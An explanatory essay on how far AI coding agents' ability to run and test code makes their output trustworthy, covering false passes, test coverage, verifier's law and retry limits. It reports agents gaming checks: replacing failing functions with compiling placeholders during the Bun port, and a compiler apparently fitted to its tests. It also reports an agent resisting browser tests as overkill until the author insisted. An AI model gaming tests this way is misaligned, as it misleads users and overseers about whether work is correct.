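# Whether being able to run code makes AI coding agents more trustworthy than image and text generators

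## The claim that code can be trusted because it can be run

A coding agent is a language model in a loop that lets it write code, run it, read the result and try again. The language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Ordinary software runs the code it writes and returns the result, such as an error message, as new text. Examples include Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison treats running code as the defining capability of these tools, and thinks a language model's output is of limited value without it.

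A text generator can be the same language model without that loop. It takes a request for a letter or a summary and returns prose. An image generator takes a description and returns a picture. A computer can store and display prose or a picture, but it can't execute either. Many people conclude from this that AI-written programs deserve more trust than AI-made images or prose, because a broken program fails when someone runs it, while a false sentence looks just like a true one.

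Programmers' trust in AI depends heavily on whether they can check its output. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 30,000 people in 2026. Of the 14,304 who answered its question about trust in AI output at work, 48% said they trust it when they can easily verify it, and only 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks including important decisions (Stack Overflow, 2026). The question covered all kinds of AI output, so the figures don't compare code with prose.

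### The vocabulary of checking

A *specification* is a statement of what an output must do or contain. For a small program that splits a restaurant bill, it might require that the total be divided as equally as whole cents allow and that the shares add up to the total. Pictures and prose can have specifications too, such as "a red bicycle against a white wall, no people".

A *test suite* is a set of inputs or actions, each paired with the result a correct program would give. For the bill splitter, it could check that $90 split among three people gives $30 each, $80 among four gives $20, and $50 between two gives $25.

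An *executable check* is a check that a computer carries out by running a program, with no person or AI model judging the result. A web form performs one when it rejects a password of fewer than eight characters. A computer also performs one when it feeds the three bills to the splitter and compares the answers.

A *false pass* is a wrong output that a check accepts. Suppose the splitter divides the total and rounds each share to the nearest cent. It gets all three test bills right. But when three people split $100, it charges each of them $33.33, for a total of $99.99, and the specification forbids the missing cent. The tests miss this error because nobody thought to include a bill that divides unevenly. Willison gives a less subtle example, in which every test of a web application passes but the web server fails to start.

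A *learned judge* is an AI model that scores outputs and can be wrong. A shop with five hundred generated pictures of that red bicycle might use one to throw out the pictures that don't match the description, but the judge may well give a high score to a bicycle with no chain.

### Willison's argument and Krycho's reply

The best-known argument that code is more trustworthy because it can be run comes from a March 2025 blog post, *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (Willison, 2025). Willison was answering developers who had lost confidence in language models after seeing one invent a function or a whole software library. He thought they had given up too soon. If a program calls a function named "next working day" from a calendar library that contains no such function, the program stops at that call with an error message naming what is missing. The programmer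 can paste the message back to the model and watch it correct the mistake, and a coding agent does the same without help. Willison calls this "a powerful form of fact checking for free". An invented date in a biography produces no error message, so catching it takes a sceptical reader with good intuitions and some skill at checking facts.

Willison's argument applies only to hallucinations, by which he means outright inventions, and not to ordinary bugs. Even an invention may not show up "the moment you run it." In a language such as Python, a call to a missing function normally causes an error only when the computer reaches that line. If the line is in the code that handles declined credit cards, the program can run without that error until a card is declined. Willison reports that when he has assumed a rarely used branch of a program worked, he has usually regretted it.

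People cite Willison's post for the advantage of code over prose, but in it he also warns that code that looks good and runs without errors may still do the wrong thing. He sees the real risk in mistakes that no compiler or interpreter (the programs that translate and run code) will catch, and writes that these "happen all the time". Language models make them harder to spot because their code usually looks excellent, with sensible names, convincing comments and a logical structure. Willison compares this to a fluent, confident chatbot answer, which tempts people to skip the fact-checking. He recommends using the program by hand to see that it works, since he believes that neither careful review nor a comprehensive set of automated tests can prove that it does the right thing.

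A week later Chris Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, granted all this for the sake of argument but drew the opposite conclusion. Whether a function exists is about the most basic fact about a piece of code, and a programmer can check it without running anything. Krycho argues that a tool that gets this wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too, so a sharp loss of confidence is the right response. Users should expect errors of every kind in everything such tools produce, from made-up functions to faults that surface in live use at the worst possible time. In Krycho's view, Willison gets good results because he has learned to expect this. Krycho takes no position on whether the tools are useful overall, but he objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model does something different when it is wrong from when it is right.

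Willison and Krycho largely agree on the facts, and both think the danger lies in mistakes that raise no error. They disagree about what a visible mistake implies. Willison considers it a minor nuisance that one run removes, whereas Krycho treats it as a sample from a larger population of mistakes, many of which no run will reveal. Krycho's inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how closely visible and hidden errors are correlated, which Krycho does not measure in the rejoinder. When an agent repairs its own crashes before handing over the program, the user never sees the invented function that Krycho would treat as a warning sign, even though subtle errors may remain.

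On another view, the producer's habits hardly matter. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets two conditions for safely handing a task to an agent: the agent must do it for less than the human wage, and the cost of checking the result must stay below a limit. Understanding how the agent works is not a condition. On this account, people can safely use AI to fold proteins or find mathematical proofs because they can verify the answer without knowing how the machine reached it. One of the paper's examples of the opposite case is thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. If this is right, Krycho's suspicion matters little wherever someone can check a program cheaply and completely, and the remaining disagreement is about how often that is possible.

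### Verifier's law

Some tasks take far more work to do than to check. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this observation into a prediction, which he called verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning runs through reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a model makes many attempts and a score strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Without a dependable way of scoring attempts there is little to learn from. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

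1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

One of his examples has all five. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps improving on the ones that score well, can search for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can instantly test whether the eleven fit and rank the attempts by the size of the outer hexagon.

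Wei illustrates the contrast between code and prose with a website and an essay. Building something like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any layperson can quickly find out whether the site is working. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. A new diet is even harder to check, because anyone can propose one in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

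The website example makes code seem a little easier to check than it is. A visitor can see that photographs upload and messages arrive, but cannot tell by clicking around whether the site stores passwords safely. Wei himself does not treat all code as easy to check. He notes that following someone else's data-processing program and verifying that it works can take as long as writing it. In many such cases, once somebody has written test cases with ample coverage, any number of candidate programs can be checked quickly, just as an answer key makes it trivial to mark a mathematics competition. Checking is then easy partly because people have done work beforehand, and it depends heavily on how much the tests cover.

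Some tasks with plain-text answers are easier to check than to solve. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared how many tool calls AI models needed to answer hard research questions with how many they needed to verify a proposed answer. Verifying took fewer calls for most of these tasks, and the gap widened as the questions got harder. A claim that names one person or one date gives a checker something definite to look up.

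Wei's first property creates a harder limit, especially for work that people judge by taste. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people disagree about the right answer, no deterministic checker (one that always gives the same verdict on the same output) can be perfectly accurate. For example, if seven out of ten people find an illustration cheerful, a checker that accepts it as cheerful contradicts three of them, and one that rejects it contradicts seven. A better checker would not help, because no single verdict agrees with everyone. Programs have the same problem wherever their specification contains a word like "intuitive".

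Verifier's law is about training, so it is not a reason to trust the code a model writes. It helps to explain why AI models have become so good at programming. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted in November 2025, made a similar point when he called verifiability the most predictive feature of what a neural network can learn to do well. But a model that is very good at a kind of task can still get it wrong when it matters to the user. The fourth property also has a catch, because a model in training learns whatever the check rewards, which is good work only to the extent that the check measures good work.

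### Three claims in one

People who say that code can be trusted because it can be run are usually making three claims: that running code exposes errors, that those errors then get corrected, and that code therefore deserves more trust than images or prose. Any one of these claims can be false even if the other two are true.

Running code exposes some errors more readily than others. A call to a missing function produces an error when the computer reaches it, but someone will notice the bill splitter's missing cent only if they try a bill that doesn't divide evenly and know what the shares should have been.

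Correcting an error is a separate step from detecting it, because an error message shows that something failed, and often where, but doesn't determine the right fix. If the bill splitter crashes when the number of diners is zero, an agent could get rid of the message by making the program ask for a valid number, or by making it ignore the error and report that everyone owes nothing.

Comparing code with images and prose also requires knowing how many errors each starts with, because the errors that remain are what matter to the user. If a model makes *E* errors, running the code exposes a share *x* of them, and the agent corrects a share *c* of those without adding new ones, then *E*(1 − *xc*) errors remain. To use invented numbers, if a program starts with 40 errors, running it exposes 90% of them, and the agent corrects 90% of those, about eight remain. A one-page summary that starts with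 five errors and gets no checking still has five. In this example, the program ends up with more errors than the summary even though only the program was checked. A full comparison would also have to consider how much harm each error would do and what checks exist for summaries and pictures.

Some programmers already act on the strongest version of the claim. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes Robert C. Martin, author of the programming manual *Clean Code*, who announced in July 2026 that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote. He relied instead on tests and quality measures, and said he had "very high confidence" in the results. Seemann first asked how anyone could then know that the code was correct. He then reasoned that reading code never caught every defect either, so the fair standard is whether the new process does better than the human one. But he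 also points out that the most common mistake in test-driven work is failing to write a test, and that a missing test is easy to overlook. He notes that Martin later backed away from using this system of checks. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits that his own careful practice has begun to converge with "vibe coding", Karpathy's name for prompting a model and forgetting that the code even exists.

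Glyph Lefkowitz (2026), in *Programming Isn't Special*, makes a different objection to the comparison. Many programmers who would not defend AI in the arts accept it in their own trade because, they argue, a program only has to do its job. Lefkowitz replies that programming is an art too, and gives an example from his own work. Programmers used to attach two extra functions to every request they sent to another computer, one for success and one for failure. The method worked, but Lefkowitz found it ugly and tedious, and designed a replacement that influenced how later programming tools handle such requests. Running the old version would never have revealed these flaws. He is writing about the value of the craft, not the reliability of agents, but his example shows that people want things from code that running it cannot confirm. He also observes that most writing is copywriting and most visual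 art is advertising. These have jobs to do as well, which a client can specify in writing.

The three claims therefore require different evidence. The evidence on exposure and correction starts with what an agent does between writing a program and handing it over.

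## How a coding agent tests its own work

Each request to a coding agent starts a series of exchanges between the language model and the software around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these exchanges in OpenAI's Codex. The software sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message for the user. If the reply is a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. A single request can take hundreds of these rounds.

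When a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, for example, the agent might go through these steps, according to Anthropic, the company that makes it:

1. Run the test suite to see which tests fail.
2. Read the error output.
3. Search for the relevant files.
4. Read those files.
5. Edit them.
6. Run the tests again.

If a test still fails, the agent goes back to the error output. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. A failing test will show up again on the next run, but a requirement that the user mentioned only at the start, and that no test covers, may not come up again.

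### What makes the loop stop

By default, the model decides when to stop working. In Codex, the loop ends when the model replies with a message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", instead of another tool request. The loop can end even if the last test run failed or the model ran no tests. Willison wrote in mid-2025 that agents carry on until they reach "a loosely defined 'done' state" or get stuck. In his experience at the time, a skilled person who then reviewed the result almost always found that it fell short.

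Users can set a stricter rule. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command that takes a goal and a limit, such as scoring at least 90 on Lighthouse, an automated web page audit, within five tries. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether it has met the goal and, if not, sends it back to work. The second model is a learned judge, but a numerical goal leaves little room for judgment. Anthropic recommends such goals, for example a count of passing tests.

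In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used no stopping rule. A short script started a new session whenever the previous one finished, and would have continued indefinitely. One agent ended its loop by accidentally shutting down the program that was running it.

### One function through the loop

Suppose an online shop charges $5 for delivery, and delivers free on orders of $100 or over. Asked for a function that works out the charge from a list of prices, an agent writes this:

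```python
def delivery_charge(prices):
    total = prices.sum()
    if total > 100:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The function contains two mistakes. The first is a call to an invented method. A method is a function attached to a particular kind of value, and Python's lists have none named "sum", although similar objects in some popular data libraries do. The agent tries the function on an order of $90 and $60, and Python stops at the second line with the message "'list' object has no attribute 'sum'". The agent reads the message, changes the line to `total = sum(prices)`, and runs the function again. It now correctly gives the $150 order free shipping and charges $5 to deliver a $40 order.

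The second mistake is still there. The sign `>` means "more than", so a customer who spends exactly $100 pays $5 for delivery. The function runs on that order without an error and returns a plausible charge. To find the mistake, someone has to try an order of exactly $100 and know that the charge should be zero. A test that checks this will fail, and the agent can then fix the mistake by changing `>` to `>=`.

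An agent may well write that test without being asked, since checking values at and around a limit is standard practice. But if the agent misread the request as "free over $100", it could make the same mistake in both the function and the test. The test would then check for a $5 charge at $100 and pass. If someone later corrected the function, the test would fail.

### What each kind of check catches

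The simplest check is parsing, which works out the structure of the program's text. A missing bracket makes parsing fail, but `prices.sum()` passes because it is grammatical Python. Compiling goes further and translates the program into a form that the machine can run. How much a compiler checks depends on the language, and even a strict one can accept a program that does nothing useful. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an example. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and works at Anthropic, which bought it. In May 2026 he had Claude agents translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents had been told to get everything to compile, and they began replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which compile easily. Sumner noticed and added a rule against such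 workarounds to the instructions, and the agents stopped using them within a few hours.

Type checking compares each value with what the program tries to do with it. If the delivery function declares that `prices` is a list of numbers, a type checker will report the missing "sum" method without running anything. It can do the same for a line that runs only when a customer's card is declined. It won't report `total > 100`, even if the sign is wrong, because any comparison of two numbers is valid. Rust's compiler checks types and much of a program's memory use, but it still missed serious mistakes in the Bun project. In one, the new code passed a connection to a library that would close it a moment later, but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. A separate Claude session, instructed to assume that the code was wrong,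 caught this by reading the change.

Unit tests run one small piece of a program on its own and compare the result with the expected one. A unit test with an order of exactly $100 would catch the delivery mistake. But unit tests can't show that the rest of the program uses the piece properly. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026) lists several such failures, including a page component that passes all its tests although the website never displays it. Similarly, the delivery function could be correct while the checkout page still calls an older one.

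Tests of the whole program start the software and use it as a customer or another program would. They can catch a form that submits normally but loses an address because the code that saves it looks for a field somebody has renamed. An agent can also do this informally. In *Agentic manual testing*, Willison tells his agents to send requests to a running web service and explore what it does. When they find a fault, he has them write a test for it before fixing it, so that the permanent suite covers it. But a test that checks only the data a program receives and stores will miss a fault that exists only on the screen.

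For those faults, the agent can control a real browser with a tool such as Microsoft's Playwright. It opens the page, clicks and types, and takes screenshots, which the model examines. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* comes with a small note-taking form and several deliberately broken versions of it. In one version, an orange panel covers the Submit button, but the expected note is already in storage. A check of the stored data passes, but clicking the button fails, and the screenshot shows why. In another, the page displays a message that note N001 was saved when the note actually saved was N002. A screenshot of that page looks fine, and only a comparison with the stored data reveals the error. It is still a matter of judgement whether the page is pleasant or easy to understand.

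An agent may not use these checks even when they are available. When the note-taking exercise's author wanted browser tests for another tool, the agent advised against them as overkill, but built them in three minutes after the author insisted. Checks can also contain mistakes. The author's script for rejecting web pages with low audit scores originally skipped any missing score, so a page with no accessibility score could pass.

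### Software with a test suite already written

A coding agent can check its work most reliably when other people have already written tests for what the software should do. It then doesn't have to decide what counts as correct, and it can't build its own misreading of the task into the tests.

HTML parsing is a good example. A parser turns the HTML text of a web page into a structure that a program can use. Much real HTML is broken, so the standard specifies in detail how a parser should handle each kind of error, and a public collection named html5lib-tests contains thousands of examples with the expected results. In Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, the programmer Emil Stenström describes building a parser against this collection in his spare time. The first version passed fewer than 1% of the tests. After much restructuring and repair it passed about 30%, and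 eventually all of them. Stenström then discarded the code because it was too slow, and took a new version from under 1% to 100%. He gives the total as more than 8,500 tests, while Willison gives 9,200. None of the other parsers Stenström tried reached 90%. He says he still doesn't know how to solve the hardest problems in HTML parsing himself.

Others can reuse a test suite like this. In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, Willison (2025) reports that it took four and a half hours to get a JavaScript version that passes the 9,200 tests.

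Stenström came to rely on the tests so heavily that he had the agent delete code that none of them ran, which cut one part of the parser from 786 lines to 453. Worried that he had gone too far, he asked for a program to generate random broken pages, a technique called fuzzing. Some of these pages crashed the parser, even though it passed every test in the collection. The agent fixed each crash and added a test for it, until the parser got through three million pages without crashing.

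More faults emerged after release. GitLab lists ten security advisories for JustHTML, several of which cover more than one fault. In versions up to 1.9.1, a page with very deeply nested elements could crash the parser. Most of the other advisories concern features beyond parsing, especially the sanitizer, which removes dangerous content such as scripts, and the conversion of pages to Markdown, a simpler text format. Many of the sanitizer faults affected only unusual settings, but OSV's *CVE-2026-74793* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one in the default sanitizer that could let an attacker's script through. Version 3.11.0 fixed it. The project relies on its own tests for the sanitizer, according to PyPI's *JustHTML* page, so the agent lost much of the advantage it had in parsing. The project's tests now have to run every line of the code, and Mozilla's support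 website uses the library, according to the same page.

In a larger example, 16 Claude agents wrote Carlini's C compiler in early 2026, producing 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux system and passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because if the check is slightly wrong, an agent "will solve the wrong problem". Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added an automatic check to block changes that broke existing code.

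For Linux itself, Carlini needed another source of right answers, because building it is one enormous task and all 16 agents kept running into the same bug. He used GCC, a long-established compiler, as a *test oracle*, a way to determine which result is right. GCC compiled most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, and different agents could look for different bugs.

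Other people soon found programs that the new compiler translated wrongly without any warning. Regehr (2026) cites a test using random programs from two generators, both from his own research group. The compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr then used one of the generators to find eleven separate bugs, cut each failing program down to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex so that it could fix the compiler. After the eleventh repair, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 further programs from each generator. Most of the bugs were basic misreadings of the rules of C that he would not expect in a serious compiler.

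Chris Lattner, who has spent much of his career building compilers, argued in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that several design choices looked like attempts to pass tests, and that the compiler would not cope well with programs outside its test suite. Regehr's results partly support him, since a 99% pass rate was a poor guide to how often those random programs would fail. But eleven small repairs would probably not have been enough if the whole design had been fitted to the original tests. Regehr is sure that more bugs remain in the parts of C that his generators don't use.

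One way to test for this kind of overfitting is to hide some tests from the agent while it works. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this in a benchmark called MirrorCode, where AI models rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on these *held-out tests*.

Bun had the largest test suite of the three projects. Its tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. After eleven days of work by up to 64 agents at a time, the new version passed all 60,624 tests on Linux and the full suite on the other systems. Sumner checked that the tests were really running and that none had been skipped. He later counted 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all of which have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.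 For example, one line both checked a condition and registered a file for live updates. The Rust version ran this line in debug builds but dropped it from release builds, so the file was never registered there. Sumner also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes.

### Test results as a training signal

The test results that show an agent its patch has failed can also help train the model behind it. They provide the kind of dependable score that Wei's law requires. In a typical set-up, the model attempts the same programming task several times in separate copies of the project. A computer runs the tests on each attempt and scores it 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.

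Suppose three attempts out of eight pass, for an average score of 0.375. In one common method, each passing attempt counts as 0.625 better than average and each failing one as 0.375 worse. Training makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time. They also need tests good enough that an attempt that passes has usually done the task. Because no person has to read the attempts, developers can run as many as their computers allow.

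Developers of text and image models have had less of this kind of signal. A text model first learns by predicting the next piece of existing text, and many image models learn by removing noise from existing pictures. These methods teach a model what writing and pictures usually look like, but neither provides a way to score a new condolence letter for tact or a new illustration for charm. For that, developers have relied heavily on people who choose the better of two outputs, and on models trained to predict those choices. Some writing tasks, such as mathematics problems with known numerical results, have answers that a computer can check, but most letters, summaries and illustrations can't be checked this way.

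## How much a passed test shows

When a program passes a test, it has given the expected result for one input. Its users want to know whether it will give the right result for every input they try later, and even a very long test suite contains only some of those. Edsger Dijkstra concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none.

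His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers, which are whole numbers of up to 27 binary digits. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor doing a billion multiplications a second could finish in about seven months, but computers now routinely multiply 64-bit numbers, and trying every pair of those at the same speed would take about 10²² years. The university's circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of its possible multiplications in its lifetime. Nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right, but testing could cover only a sample.

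However, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's sentence, points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, someone can prove it correct by trying them all. This is practical when the set is small. If the bill splitter only has to handle bills of up to $1,000 and groups of two to twenty people, there are 1.9 million cases. A computer can quickly run through them and check that the shares always add up to the total and never differ by more than a cent. This would expose the missing cent, and a splitter that passed would be correct for every bill in that range. The delivery function has too many possible inputs for this, since an order of five items, each costing up to $100, has about 10²⁰ possible price lists.

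A few tests can still show a lot to someone who knows how the program works. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra describes studying the inside of a mechanism to establish that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. The delivery function only adds up the prices and compares the total with $100, so anyone who has read it can see that if it handles orders of $99.99, $100 and $100.01 correctly, it will handle nearly all others correctly. Someone who hasn't read it can't conclude this from the same three passes, because the function might treat orders of more than ten items differently. So a programmer who stops reading an agent's code, as Robert C. Martin said he had, learns less from each test.

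Dijkstra was mainly worried about large programs, because a small doubt about each part adds up to a large doubt about the whole. If each of a program's 100 parts has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### Finding bugs and ruling them out

Wei's verifier's law concerns tasks that are easier to check than to do, but how easy software is to check depends on the claim being checked. If a reviewer says that the delivery function overcharges customers who spend exactly $100, one run can show whether that is true. The claim that the function never overcharges anyone covers every possible order, so no single run can prove it. An agent can therefore find bugs, fix them and confirm each repair without establishing that the program is correct. When it stops finding bugs, there may be none left, or it may be unable to find the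 rest.

In theory, checking programs can be much harder than writing them. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. People who expect checking to remain easy can fairly reply that nobody has to accept every possible program. A customer can send back anything too complicated to follow and ask for a simpler version or for a proof to go with it.

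A customer can send back a program that is visibly hard to check, but has no reason to send back one that looks simple and is subtly wrong. It is hard to learn from experience how common such programs are. Programmers can usually confirm a bug once someone has pointed it out, but this is weak evidence that checking is manageable, because they would not notice bugs that nobody can recognise, however many there were.

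The problem is worse when someone is trying to exploit the program, because an attacker needs to find only one input that the programmer overlooked.

### The rule of three

Testing can put an upper limit on a program's failure rate, even if it can't show that the program never fails. Suppose a program fails on 1% of the inputs that people give it, and a tester tries 300 of those inputs at random. The chance that all 300 succeed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the failure rate were higher, a run without failures would be even less likely. So 300 random trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

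The general version, called the *rule of three*, is that if *n* independent, representative trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the failure rate is *r*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on *r*. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

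A 1% limit on the failure rate may not be very reassuring. Software for a shop with a million orders a day could pass 300 random trials and still get nearly 10,000 orders wrong every day. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and the tester needs a way to know the right answer for each one.

Most test suites don't meet the rule's conditions, so 300 passing tests do not show that a program works 99% of the time. People write tests for the cases they think of, which aren't a random sample of what users will do. The tests are also often not independent. Ten orders between $20 and $60 all put the delivery function through the same steps, so if one passes, the other nine almost certainly will too. If an agent repairs the program until the suite passes, the final run leaves out the earlier failures. The rule requires new trials run after the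 last change.

Hand-picked tests can still be much better at finding bugs. Suppose one order in 500 comes to exactly $100. A sample of 300 random orders would miss the delivery function's second mistake about 55% of the time. A programmer who thinks to test the limit will catch it with one test, but nobody can convert that skill into a failure rate.

Random tests can put an upper limit on a program's failure rate. After Regehr fixed bugs in Carlini's C compiler, it translated about 200,000 random programs from each generator without a mistake, so by the rule of three its failure rate on such programs is below about 1 in 67,000. This limit doesn't apply to programs written by people, which differ from random ones.

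### How likely passing code is to be right

The rule of three ignores what is already known about the program's author. A user who knows how often an agent gets this kind of task right can combine that with what the tests show. The calculation needs three numbers:

- *p* is the share of the agent's attempts that are right.
- *s* is the chance that a right program passes the tests.
- *f* is the chance that a wrong program passes them, which makes it the rate of false passes among wrong programs.

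Imagine 1,000 attempts at tasks that the agent gets right 60% of the time, with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.3. Of the 600 right programs, 570 pass. Of the 400 wrong ones, 120 pass. That makes 690 passing programs, of which 570, or 83%, are right. On harder tasks, where only 10% of attempts are right, 95 right programs pass along with 270 wrong ones, and only 26% of the passing programs are right. The tests are equally good in both cases. As a formula:

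P(right | pass) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The top of the fraction is the share of all attempts that are right and pass, and the bottom is the share that pass at all. With *s* held at 0.95, the formula gives these chances that a passing program is right:

| Attempts that are right (*p*) | *f* = 30% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
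| 30% | 58% | 89% | 98% |
| 10% | 26% | 68% | 91% |

A pass therefore means least on the tasks the agent finds hardest, which may well be the ones where the user most wants reassurance. If the agent kept repairing its program until it passed the suite, the user also learns nothing by running the same suite again. Every program passes that second run, right or wrong, so *s* and *f* are both 1 and the formula gives back *p*.

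Running a different suite can help. If code that passed the first suite has a 26% chance of being right, passing a second suite with the same *s* and *f* raises that chance to 53%. But this assumes that the two suites' errors are independent. If one agent misread the request and wrote both suites, the second will probably accept the same wrong programs as the first.

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides real values of *s* and *f*. The researchers had agents write tests for 619 reported problems in existing software. They then ran these tests on about 82,600 patches (proposed changes to existing programs) that the projects' official tests had already sorted into right and wrong. Tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rejected 89% of the wrong patches, the highest rate, but accepted only 50% of the right ones. Tests by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 74% of the wrong patches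 and accepted 76% of the right ones.

Putting these averages into the formula gives results close to the invented example. If 60% of attempts are right, a patch that passes GPT-5.6-sol's tests has an 87% chance of being right, and one that passes Opus 4.8's has an 82% chance. If 10% are right, the chances are 33% and 25%. GPT-5.6-sol's tests accept fewer than half as many wrong patches as Opus 4.8's, but they also reject half of the right ones, which offsets much of that advantage. An agent whose correct program fails a test will also go back to "repair" it.

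One of GPT-5.6-sol's test suites, for the web server Caddy, made both kinds of error. It didn't check the order of a list of addresses, which the official tests do check, so it accepted a patch that counted as wrong. It also required an error message when a certain setting was empty, which neither the request nor the official tests call for, so it rejected a patch that counted as right. The model's tests detected the original problem and judged every patch correctly on only 9% of the tasks. Lu and colleagues had removed the easiest tasks beforehand, so agents' tests for routine work may be better. The official tests that served as the answer key also let some wrong patches through.

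The formula applies equally to a learned judge that accepts or rejects pictures, if someone has measured how often the judge accepts good pictures and how often it accepts bad ones. A test suite deserves more trust than such a judge only if its *f* is lower or its *s* is higher.

### Retrying until the tests pass

When code fails its tests, an agent can try again. More attempts make it more likely that some version will pass, but they don't make a passing version any more likely to be correct. Some researchers hoped that enough attempts would let a cheap model do the work of an expensive one, but *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this problem limits the approach.

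On the hard task, where 10% of attempts are right, a single attempt has a 36.5% chance of passing. With up to ten attempts, the chance that one passes rises to about 99%, but the program that passes still has only a 26% chance of being right. Retrying therefore raises the user's chance of getting a right program from 9.5% to 26%, and the chance of getting a wrong one that passed its tests from 27% to 73%.

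When tasks differ in difficulty, programs that take more attempts to pass are also less likely to be right. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks, and 90% of its attempts are right on half of them and 10% on the other half, with *s* and *f* as before. About 24% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. Most of the easy tasks are then finished, so the second attempts are mainly at hard ones, and about 52% of the programs that pass on the second attempt are wrong.

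Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in two collections of short programming exercises. They sampled up to 1,000 solutions per exercise from each model, checked them with the original tests, and then used a much larger set of tests to find out which passing solutions were correct. In one exercise, a program had to select the positive numbers from a list. One solution converted every number to a whole number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

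Weaker models produced more false passes. Even with unlimited retries, several of them would have been less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. The researchers also calculated that if a wrong program that passes does four times as much harm as a right one does good, no more than five attempts are worth making with any of the four models they examined. If the harm were great enough, the user would be better off not asking at all.

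The models in this study are old, and newer ones get far more of these exercises right. But the limit applies to any model when the check sometimes accepts wrong work and the user takes the first answer that passes. It disappears only if *f* is zero, as it is for a computer program that checks mathematical proofs.

Stroebl and colleagues only tested models that started afresh on each attempt. A coding agent revises its program after a failure, so its fifth attempt may be much better than its first. But if a wrong program passes the tests, the agent gets no error message and so has no reason to revise it.

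### False passes on real software

Much of the evidence on false passes comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people reported in well-known open-source Python projects. For each problem, an agent gets the report and the project's code, and submits a patch. A computer then runs tests that failed before the problem was fixed and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the problems to remove those with vague reports or unfair tests.

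The tests come from the projects themselves. The programmer who originally fixed the problem usually wrote them to check that fix. They were not designed to catch every way another fix could be wrong.

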